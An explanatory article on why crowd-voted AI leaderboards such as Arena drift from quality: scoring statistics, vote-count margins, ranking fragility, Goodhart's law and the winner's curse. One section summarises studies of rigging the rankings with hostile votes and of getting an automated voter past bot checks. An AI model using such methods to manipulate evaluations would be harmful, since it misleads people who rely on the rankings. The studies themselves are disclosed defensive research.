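# Why public ratings of AI-generated work drift from quality: selection, voters and the limits of crowd scores

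## What is a crowd score, and what is it supposed to measure?

A crowd score is a number computed from many people's votes or ratings and used to rank the works they judged or the systems that made them. Since 2023, crowd scores have become one of the main ways to compare generative AI models, which write answers, draw pictures or compose music on request. The best known come from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models without knowing which is which.

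One Arena visitor asked for a list of things to do with a girlfriend in Lille, in northern France. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, prints the request with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Both answers are long, cheerful numbered lists that include the Palais des Beaux-Arts and a day trip to Bruges. GPT-4 also suggests a boat tour and the zoo, while Llama 2 suggests the Christmas market and a Michelin-starred restaurant. A visitor voting on such a pair sees the answers side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B, and can ask follow-up questions before picking either model, calling a tie, or pressing a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's rankings come from millions of these votes.

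The site opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at UC Berkeley and the research group LMSYS. It later became LMArena and, in 2026, Arena. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. By May 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, and in January 2026 Arena reported another 50 million since that May. For June 2026, AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* reports 82 million votes in total and more than 10 million visitors a month. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) gives just over 10 million votes, which conflicts with Arena's January count. The format is also used for other tasks. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to complete data-analysis reports and lists earlier versions for code completion and for questions about scientific literature.

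Arena is also a company. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Constantin reports that by June 2026 revenue was running at $100 million a year, though the chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on usage and is not recurring. In October 2026 investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Some of the labs whose models Arena ranks are therefore also its customers, and they have reason to care about their rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the site, calls it the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with great influence on the press, the industry and academic research.

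### Stars, likes and pairwise votes

A star rating is an absolute judgement of one artefact (a single generated work, such as an answer, an image or a song), made on a scale that the rater mostly defines. A like is cruder because it records only approval. A person who disliked a song and a person who never heard it both add nothing to the total, which also depends heavily on how many people came across the song. A pairwise vote is a choice between two artefacts shown together.

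Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because they saw no practical way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Two visitors who agree about which answer is better will cast the same pairwise vote, even if one would give nearly everything four stars and the other would give nearly everything two.

Arena's records show that voters' standards also shift over time. Voters can pick the better of two answers, which is a relative judgment, or choose "both are bad", which is an absolute one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the two kinds of judgment using 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Fourteen of these pairs met often in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But during 2024, when most of the votes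 were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. "Both are bad" votes also became more common among the same voters (or at least the same network addresses), so a change in who voted cannot fully explain the rise.

Their account of this is simple. Suppose a voter sees two answers of perceived quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ and has a threshold $r$ below which no answer is acceptable. The voter rejects both when $\max(q_A, q_B) < r$, and otherwise picks the better one. As better models appear, $r$ rises and more pairs fail. But $r$ plays no direct part in deciding whether $q_A$ is larger than $q_B$. (It could still have an indirect effect, since a higher threshold changes which comparisons end in a decisive vote. That the stronger model's share stayed flat is therefore something Chen and colleagues found in the data, and the arithmetic did not guarantee it.)

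Pairwise votes don't show whether either answer is any good, though, and absolute verdicts are not a reliable substitute. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, which is a large improvement. Yet "both are bad" took 19.4% of votes across all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so someone looking only at the absolute verdicts would have concluded that models had not improved.

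Arena visitors vote on pairs of answers, and the leaderboard combines those votes to rank models. In an online contest for pictures or stories, a single entry can stay on display and gather thousands of votes, which produce a score for that entry. An Arena answer usually gets only one vote, from the person who asked for it, so a model's score is based on votes across many different requests, about 8,000 per model by January 2024. The score is an average over whatever visitors happened to ask. In that early period, 77% of the conversations were in English, and most were short, with an average of 1.3 turns. A highly ranked model can easily write the worse list for Lille, and a model's score can move because people ask different things, even if the model hasn't changed.

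### From votes to Arena points

The obvious way to turn votes into a ranking is to count how often each model wins. As Singh and colleagues point out, this ignores the opposition: a model that wins 60% of its battles against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the strengths of models A and B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

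$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

When the two strengths are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's advantage in strength grows. To estimate the strengths, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves them unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and the analyst has to fix one model's strength arbitrarily.

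In its first months, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Under Elo, recent votes count more than old ones, and the same votes in a different order produce different ratings. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which gave steadier ratings and more precise confidence intervals.

The site kept the chess scale. An Arena score is the Bradley-Terry strength multiplied by about 173.7 (which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), plus a constant. With scores $S_A$ and $S_B$ the formula becomes

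$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

so that a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. For smaller leads:

| Lead in Arena points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A model with a 10-point lead should win about 514 of every 1,000 votes and lose 486, because $10^{-10/400}$ is about 0.944 and 1 divided by 1.944 is 0.514. (A tie can count as half a win for each side.) The calculation also works in reverse. If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the odds are 640 to 360, or 1.78, and A's lead is 173.7 times the natural logarithm of 1.78, or 100 points. A lead that looks respectable on a leaderboard can correspond to a very slight preference. On the first leaderboard, in May 2023, the seventh-place model had 944 points and the eighth-place model had 932, so the seventh should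 beat the eighth 51.7% of the time.

These conversions hold only if the votes behave as the model requires, and Singh and colleagues name the assumptions that matter most for Arena.

One requirement of a crowd score is unbiased sampling, which means the votes counted must be representative of how each model performs. Pairs of models don't have to meet equally often. Arena deliberately showed closely matched models together more often because those comparisons were the most uncertain, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to votes on pairs that were more likely to be shown. The correction works because Arena's operators know those probabilities. It doesn't account for someone filtering the results afterwards, for instance when a developer tests several versions of a model in private and publishes only the best.

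The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive: if voters prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. It fixes the size of the preference too. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A must lead C by 200 and win 76% of their battles, even if the two have never been compared. Real preferences may not fit this pattern. A might beat B on coding requests, B beat C on style, and C beat A because voters find A's tone irritating. Chiang and colleagues address part of this problem by using confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples when the Bradley-Terry formula is only approximately right, and by deriving an alternative score for preferences that form a cycle. But those intervals are for the best-fitting strength, and they do not guarantee that a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate for any particular pair.

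The comparisons also have to be connected, meaning that a chain of battles links every model to every other. Suppose six models are split into two groups of three, and each model has only faced others in its own group. The votes would rank the models within each group, but adding 500 points to every model in one group would fit the votes equally well. Arena mixes its pairings enough to avoid a complete split, but retiring models can still leave fewer links between old and new ones.

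### What has to count as quality

Arena describes its leaderboards as ranking models by how often people prefer them in battles. Taken literally, that description covers only the preferences of the site's own visitors. People who consult the ranking usually want to know something else, such as which model gives correct answers or would be most useful at work. They use the score as a proxy for qualities that are hard to measure directly.

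What a crowd score stands in for varies from one request to the next. Besides the Lille question, Chiang and colleagues print one asking whether *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* came out first. Both models correctly answered *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, which is 71 years older. Another user wanted a game like Hangman that draws a snowman. GPT-4 wrote a program that ran, while Llama 2 described the steps but supplied no program. Most people would agree on what a good answer to either request is. The request for a romantic weekend in Lille has no single right answer, and a voter might reasonably go by accuracy, originality, length or charm. GPT-4-Turbo, the AI model the researchers used as a judge for these examples, rated the film and Lille questions ties and chose GPT-4 for the snowman game.

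Any crowd score can be split into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{systematic gap} + \text{sampling noise}$$

Quality is whatever the reader of the ranking wants the score to measure, expressed on the same scale as the score. Sampling noise comes from which votes happened to come in, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. The systematic gap remains however many votes the site collects. It comes from who votes, how the site collects votes, and surface features that please voters without making the work better in the sense the reader cares about.

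Suppose specialists who check every fact would find models A and B equally accurate, but A lays out its answers more attractively, and Arena's visitors would choose it 64% of the time over an unlimited number of votes. In the first 1,000 votes, A happens to win 655, which gives it a measured lead of 111 points. If quality means accuracy, none of that lead comes from quality; 100 points are a systematic gap and 11 are noise. Another million votes would remove nearly all of the noise but would not reduce the systematic gap.

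If quality instead means what Arena's visitors prefer when they vote on their own requests, the same votes still give a 111-point lead, but 100 of those points now reflect quality and the systematic gap is zero. Neither definition is wrong. A company choosing a model for casual conversation might well want the second, and some people think preference is the right target in any case. But we have to define quality before we can say whether a score has drifted from it, or how far.

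Much of the argument about leaderboards doesn't define the quality that scores are supposed to measure. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena said it believed an open site would attract users who "accurately reflect the broader set of LLM users" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). This defines quality as the preferences of chatbot users in general and claims that Arena's voters differ little from those users, which surveys of the two groups could test. Singh and colleagues use a different standard when they warn of models fitted to the site "rather than general model quality", but that phrase doesn't specify whose judgement of quality counts.

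### Goodhart's law

The makers of AI models can see the public's scores, and they act on them. The resulting problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy. Each tended to target the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

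The version most people now quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, which is about the auditing of British universities.

In Goodhart's wording, a relationship between two things, such as money and inflation, will *tend* to fail under pressure. Strathern's wording is about the measure alone and allows no exceptions. Goodhart's is more useful for crowd scores because it describes something a researcher could check. Suppose that among models whose makers paid no attention to Arena, those with higher scores were also more accurate. If Goodhart is right, this correlation may weaken among models that their makers chose or trained for a high score. It might weaken a little or a lot, and it might survive for some kinds of request. Under the popular wording, Strathern's,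 the score would be worthless as soon as anyone aimed at it. That is a much stronger claim, and the experience of central banks in the 1970s does not support it.

To rise on the leaderboard, a maker needs a higher total score, and a point counts the same whether it comes from a more accurate model, a layout that voters happen to like, or a lucky run of votes. If accuracy is the harder way to gain a point, most of the effort to raise the score will go into the other sources.

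## How many votes does a ranking need, and how few can overturn it?

A lucky run of votes can carry a model only so far, and on Arena the distance is easy to work out. Suppose a model has fought $n$ battles against opponents exactly as strong as itself. It should win half of them, but the share it actually wins varies by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/n}$, or $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Differences in Bradley-Terry strength are log odds, and near one half the log odds change four times as fast as the share does. The standard error of the strength is therefore $2/\sqrt{n}$, and multiplying by 173.7 converts it to Arena points:

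$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the measured score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the score that unlimited votes would give.

| Votes for the model | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.7 | ±68 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | ±12 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±7 |

Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Comparing two models takes more again, because both scores contain errors. If each has $n$ votes against other opponents, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, and a 10-point lead only reaches the 95% margin when

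$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} = 10$$

which gives about 9,300 votes for each model. Even then, the measured lead will fall short of 10 points about half the time, so a true 10-point lead has only an even chance of showing up as a clear difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 19,000 votes each.

The calculation assumes evenly matched opponents whose exact scores we already know, no ties, and independent votes. Lopsided battles are less informative. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) approximates the variance of a model's estimated strength as 1 divided by the sum of $p(1-p)$ over its battles, where $p$ is its chance of winning each one. An even battle adds 0.25 to the sum, while a battle between models 400 points apart adds 0.083, a third as much. Ties reduce the error,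 because each counts as half a win, which is never far from the expected result. If 30% of votes are ties, the error falls by about 16%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that votes are independent. Visitors may vote as often as they like, according to Arena's *FAQ*. One person's votes probably resemble each other. If each visitor cast ten of a model's votes, and the correlation between votes by the same person were 0.05, the variance would be 1.45 times as large, and the number of votes needed would rise from 9,300 to about 13,500.

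Despite these simplifications, the formula comes close to the margins Arena publishes. On Arena's text leaderboard, a Google model with 4,273 votes had 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, and another with 20,779 votes had 1,522, plus or minus 5. The formula gives margins of 10.4 and 4.7. For models with very many votes, Arena's margins are a little wider than the formula's (at 84,375 votes, 3 points compared with 2.3), presumably because uncertainty about the opponents then matters more.

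Arena also uses these margins to calculate a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could have given all the models' confidence intervals. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The two Google models each had a spread of 1 to 3. A Moonshot model in 24th place, with 3,995 votes, had a spread of 9 to 50. This rule is stricter than the test above, because two models 10 points apart have separate intervals only once each margin is under 5 points, which requires about 18,500 votes per model.

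Arena lists models long before that. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) set a threshold of 3,000 votes, or fewer if the interval distinguished a model from its neighbours. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes and "typically more". With 1,000 votes, a model with a true score of 1,503, which was the sixth-placed model's score on that text leaderboard, could easily appear anywhere from second place to 28th.

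Most models have far more votes than the minimum. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) showed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking, an average of about 43,000 per model because each vote compares two models. But new models start with few votes, and they are often the ones people most want to compare. Gemini 4 Carbon led that day by 7 points, which means it would be expected to win about 51% of votes against the second-place model.

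Collecting votes faster can also introduce new biases. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. The new votes narrowed the intervals but favoured whichever model was on the left, so Arena had to add a correction.

### Works with only a handful of ratings

A picture or story might have only three ratings, and sorting such works by their average can rank equally liked works far apart. Imagine 1,000 stories, each of which 80% of readers would like. Half have 3 ratings and half have 300. Of the 500 stories with 3 ratings, about 256 will have a perfect average, since the chance of three likes is $0.8^3$, or 51.2%. The other 244 will have at most two likes, for an average of 67% or less. Nearly all the stories with 300 ratings will average between 73% and 87%.

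So the sorted list has 256 little-rated stories at the top, then the 500 well-rated ones, then the remaining 244 little-rated stories at the bottom, even though no story is better than any other. With a hundredth of the ratings, a story's average has ten times the standard error, and the extremes of the list go to whatever has the largest errors. (At the top, this is a case of the winner's curse: works that people pick for their high scores tend to be worse than those scores.)

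Suppose picture A has 3 likes from 3 ratings and picture B has 285 from 300, or 95%. A has the higher average, but we know much less about how many people would like it. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because for A it is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/3}$, or zero, which would mean we could be certain from three likes that everyone would like the picture.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true share $p$ that would make the observed share $\hat{p}$ unsurprising, using the standard error that $p$ itself implies:

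$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For picture A, $\hat{p}$ is 1 and $n$ is 3. If we square both sides and divide by $1-p$, we get $1-p \le 3.84p/3$, so $p$ must be at least $3/6.84$, or 43.8%. A's interval therefore runs from 43.8% to 100%. The same calculation for B gives 91.9% to 96.9%. A site that sorts by the lower end of the interval would rank B far ahead of A.

A Bayesian average starts from what is typical and lets the ratings move the score away from it. If the typical picture gets a share $m$ of likes, and we give that expectation the weight of $C$ ratings, the score is

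$$\frac{Cm + \text{likes}}{C + n}$$

With $m$ at 80% and $C$ at 10, picture A scores 11/13, or 84.6%, and B scores 293/310, or 94.5%. B comes out ahead whenever $C$ is greater than about 1, so the exact choice of $C$ matters little here. For star ratings, a reasonable value for $C$ is the variance of individual ratings of the same work divided by the variance of true averages between works. If works differ greatly in quality, a few ratings are informative and $C$ should be small.

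Sorting by the Wilson lower bound ranks every new work low until it has enough ratings, and if visitors mostly look at the top of the list, a good new work may never get enough. The Bayesian average places a new work near the middle. A picture with no likes from 3 ratings would score 61.5% under the Bayesian average and zero under the Wilson lower bound. Both methods treat the raters as a random sample of the people whose opinion matters. If A's three likes came from the artist's friends, neither calculation would reveal it.

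Models can have a similar problem on smaller leaderboards. On one of Arena's, the first-placed model had 605 votes and a margin of 25 points, and it was 19 points ahead of a runner-up with 2,927 votes. That isn't enough to separate them. (It doesn't mean the leader was merely lucky, as what appears to be the same model also led the overall text ranking.)

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few votes they would need to delete to change a leaderboard's top model. Their main dataset was a public release of 57,477 Arena votes.

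They could not test every set of deletions, because there are 1.65 billion ways to delete just two of those votes and each would require fitting all the scores again. Instead, they gave every vote a weight, 1 if it counted and 0 if not, and calculated from a single fit how a small change in each weight would affect the gap between two models' scores. A vote's influence depends largely on how surprising it was. If a model should beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, a loss to that opponent counts 0.95 against its score, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

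Huang and colleagues then took pairs of models, starting with the most closely ranked, deleted the votes that did most to keep one ahead of the other, and refitted all the scores. The refitting confirmed that every reversal they report is real. The shortcut can still miss reversals, especially when several votes matter jointly but none stands out alone.

Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. (The paper is inconsistent about which one originally led.) In the deleted votes, the runner-up had lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which both ranked far below it. One voter had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge both pairs of answers, and each time it judged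 that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five, and deleting one changed which were in the top ten.

The MT-bench ranking was much harder to overturn. MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, answered by six models and judged by 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students. Changing the leader from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required deleting 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.74%). Huang and colleagues think the ranking was probably harder to change because of the expert raters and the quality of the questions.

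I put more weight on the questions and the choice of models than on the raters. When an AI model judged MT-bench answers instead of people, changing the leader still required removing 1.67% of the votes, compared with 0.018% for AI-judged Arena battles. The size of the lead also matters a great deal. After Huang and colleagues removed every Arena battle involving the second-placed model, overturning the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. Rankings can be fragile even when no voters are involved, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top basketball team.

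These are worst-case deletions, and random ones are much less likely to change the leader. Huang and colleagues also deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random, about 575 of them, and repeated this 100 times. The leader kept its place in 77 trials, and in 97 when they deleted only 0.1%. Random 1% deletions never changed the leader on any other dataset they tested.

The result shows that the lead was tiny, which a confidence interval would also have shown. For a model with 5,000 votes against equals, deleting one loss adds about 0.07 points to its score, and deleting even a very surprising loss adds only about twice that. Two deletions can therefore overturn only a lead of a small fraction of a point, while the standard error with 5,000 votes is about 5 points. The result is a good reason not to care which of the two previews came first. It doesn't show that anyone tampered with the votes, or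 that GPT-4's lead over much weaker models was in doubt.

Worst-case deletion still adds to what a confidence interval shows, because it tests whether a conclusion depends on a few particular votes. The interval describes how scores would vary across new samples of votes, and it usually assumes those votes are independent, which the deletion test does not. Treating models with overlapping intervals as tied makes a ranking more robust, but a model can still fall just outside the tie. When Huang and colleagues applied the test to rankings with such ties, deleting 29 votes (0.05%) was enough to bring another model into the tie for first place on Arena.

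Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversing votes and adding new ones. Reversing a vote is the same as deleting it and adding its opposite, so it should have about twice the effect of deleting it. The table compares the fewest deletions Huang and colleagues found with the fewest reversals Oyarhoseini and colleagues found.

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions to change the leader | Reversals to change the leader |
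|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web pages and apps) | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

The counts are best read as upper limits on how few votes can overturn a ranking. On WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 deletions where Huang and colleagues needed 18, so the count clearly depends on the details of the search and how the ratings are fitted. Adding votes was less effective than deleting them, but nine extra votes could change Arena's leader through the choice of which models met, even when the higher-rated model won every added battle.

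They also set a stricter test, in which the overtaking model's whole interval had to end up above the other's. Across the datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average. For example, swapping 22nd and 23rd place on Arena took 19 deletions instead of 2.

The ranking as a whole was much harder to change than its first place. Thirty reversals, chosen to change the ranking as much as possible, lowered Kendall's $\tau$ to about 0.985, where 1 means two rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With 64 models there are 2,016 pairs, so about 15 of them changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect. Removing an entire model did far more, so a site can reorder its leaderboard just by retiring one. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed Arena's most influential model, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank,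 one of them by 10 places.

### Careless and hostile votes

Some visitors may vote without reading the responses. To measure the effect, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) took the same public Arena votes, treated them as correct, and replaced 10% with random choices. Of the three models it followed, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st. With 1% random votes, the largest change was two places.

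This is weaker evidence of damage than it may seem. The three models together appeared in under 10% of the battles, so on average each had fewer than 2,000 votes and a standard error of about 8 points or more. When models have similar scores, an error of that size can move a model several places even if no voter is careless.

With many votes, random clicking mainly narrows the gaps between scores. If 10% of votes are coin tosses, a model that would otherwise get 64% of the votes gets 62.6%, and its 100-point lead shrinks to about 90. More votes will not restore the missing 10 points, but the order of the models should stay roughly the same.

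Nobody knows how many Arena votes are careless, and finding them is difficult because careful people disagree as well. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and no time limit. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across five aspects of the answers and four pairs of models, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter that discarded everyone who disagreed with the majority would discard many honest votes too. (Statistical models of rater reliability try to separate the two using each person's whole voting record.)

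Hostile votes do more harm because they all push the same way. If a model has $n$ votes from matches with equally rated models and its supporters add $m$ votes in its favour, its score rises by about $347m/n$ points. With 10,000 honest votes, 100 hostile ones add 3.5 points, which is one standard error. Chance error shrinks as honest votes accumulate, but supporters who keep supplying 1% of the votes keep the score 3.5 points too high, so hostile voting is part of the systematic gap. In Zhao and colleagues' test, 10% hostile votes raised Llama-2-7b from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7b from 36th to 29th.

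Two simulations from January 2025 used about 1.7 million past Arena votes to estimate how hard the rankings are to manipulate. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), working with Arena's developers, found that moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 hostile votes, and usually fewer than 1,000. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Near the bottom, where models had fewer votes, 381 were enough to lift the last model four places. Any one model appears in only a small share of battles, so an attacker would have needed about 206,000 conversations to raise the fifth-placed model to first.

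In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient strategy that improved a model's rank with hundreds of votes. They count every battle the attacker enters, so the comparable figure from the other simulation is the 18,000 conversations it took to raise the fifth-placed model by one place. Both teams worked offline and warned Arena in advance. At the time, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

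Real attacks would also have to get past Arena's defences. In May 2025 LMArena listed bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each network address, checks for malicious users, and a delay before publication that lets staff fix problems. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records a filter added that September that removes votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Earlier, in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues had got an automated program past the bot checks, though it cast only ties to avoid distorting the results.

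Yangsibo Huang and colleagues conclude that such defences can make manipulation much more expensive but cannot rule it out, because a rich enough attacker could pay real people to vote. Stronger measures also have drawbacks for everyone else. Adding small random errors to the published scores makes hostile voters easier to detect but makes the public ranking less accurate. Requiring visitors to log in makes fake accounts more expensive, but people who no longer feel anonymous may use the site differently.

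## Why is the top-ranked item usually worse than its score?

The top score on a ranking is usually too high, even if every voter is honest and careful. Suppose three models are equally good and each has 3,000 votes. Their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the model whose score is most overestimated will come first. On average, the leader's score will be 0.85 standard errors too high, or about 5 points. With ten equal models, it will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average, or nearly 10 points.

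Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated these multiples and named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about business decisions, such as how to develop an oil field, in which an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to come first.

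Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) include a short proof that doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, the best option is the one with the highest true value, and an option's excess is its estimate minus its true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its excess is at least as large. Errors don't affect which option is best, so if the estimates are unbiased, the best option's excess averages zero and the winner's must average zero or more.

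The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. If three true values are one standard error apart, the best option comes first 73% of the time and the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average. At three standard errors apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the error to a faulty simulation in a published correction.) The effect also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. If a site's readers are generous to every story, all the scores rise together and the order doesn't change.

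If all the scores are equally precise, the model with the highest score is still the best bet. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the mistake is to take the winner's score at face value.

The older term "winner's curse" comes from auctions where several companies bid for something worth the same to all of them, and the one that overestimates its value most wins. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that a bidder with a perfect estimate beats nine others only if all nine guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. For the same reason, stories with only three ratings can keep equally good stories with hundreds of ratings out of first place.

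### How much of a winning score is luck?

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 language-model leaderboards, none of which uses public votes. Twelve are task benchmarks, which score models on fixed tasks, such as repairing software or serving simulated airline customers. In the other two, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, an AI model judges the answers.

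The same arithmetic applies to votes because a benchmark score and a crowd score are both estimates from a sample. A benchmark uses a few hundred of the tasks it could have included, and Arena uses the votes that happened to come in. In both cases the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the leaderboard puts the highest estimate first. The errors differ in size, though. A model that solves 79% of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, while a win rate over 43,000 even battles, roughly the average number on Arena, has a standard error of 0.24 points.

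Nobody knows the models' true scores, so Xu and colleagues estimate how much luck added to each winning score by resampling the benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks, each a software issue to resolve. They draw 268 of these at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on that draw. They then measure how far the score of the top model on that draw exceeds the same model's score on all 500 tasks. Their estimate is the average excess over 5,000 draws, multiplied by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or 0.73, because scores on a smaller draw are noisier than scores on the full benchmark.

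Statisticians call this an m-out-of-N bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but it would tend to preserve small chance gaps in the original scores as if they were real differences between models. Drawing fewer tasks adds enough noise to outweigh those gaps, so models with similar scores can change rank.

Xu and colleagues' Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER) combines the adjusted scores with each model's plausible range of ranks. Their adjustments to the top score ranged from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks. Seven of the 14 adjustments were larger than one point. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the adjustment lowered both to 78.3%. Thirteen entries were close enough to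 belong to the leading group.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of inflation in the top score. Those seven records weren't necessarily luck, because the previous record was probably inflated too, so some of the inflation cancels in the difference. The 0.9-point estimate is also for the 2026 leaders, not the entries that set these records. Still, a half-point gain on this benchmark is weak evidence of a better model.

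Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, choosing the top model on one half and scoring it again on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points on the new tasks. After the adjustment, the average error was 0.73. The drop would be smaller on the full leaderboards, because a whole benchmark is less noisy than half of one.

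The adjustment is right only on average, and it can subtract too much. In one simulation, two models had true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better one nearly always won, so the winner's score was barely inflated, but the method still subtracted about 0.18 points. When the true scores were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the adjustment reduced the inflation in the winner's score from 1.2 points to 0.2. The size of the leading group also depends on the method. When Xu and colleagues allowed results on tasks from the same software project to be correlated, the group on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 13 entries to 4, though the estimated inflation hardly changed.

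On Arena, luck should matter less for models with many votes. If three equally good models led the ranking with 43,000 votes each, the top model's score would be only about 1.4 points too high. But Xu and colleagues correct only for the sample of tasks, and they note that "debiasing a score does not validate its underlying metric". The same applies to votes, because the systematic gap also affects which model wins.

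### The best of 50

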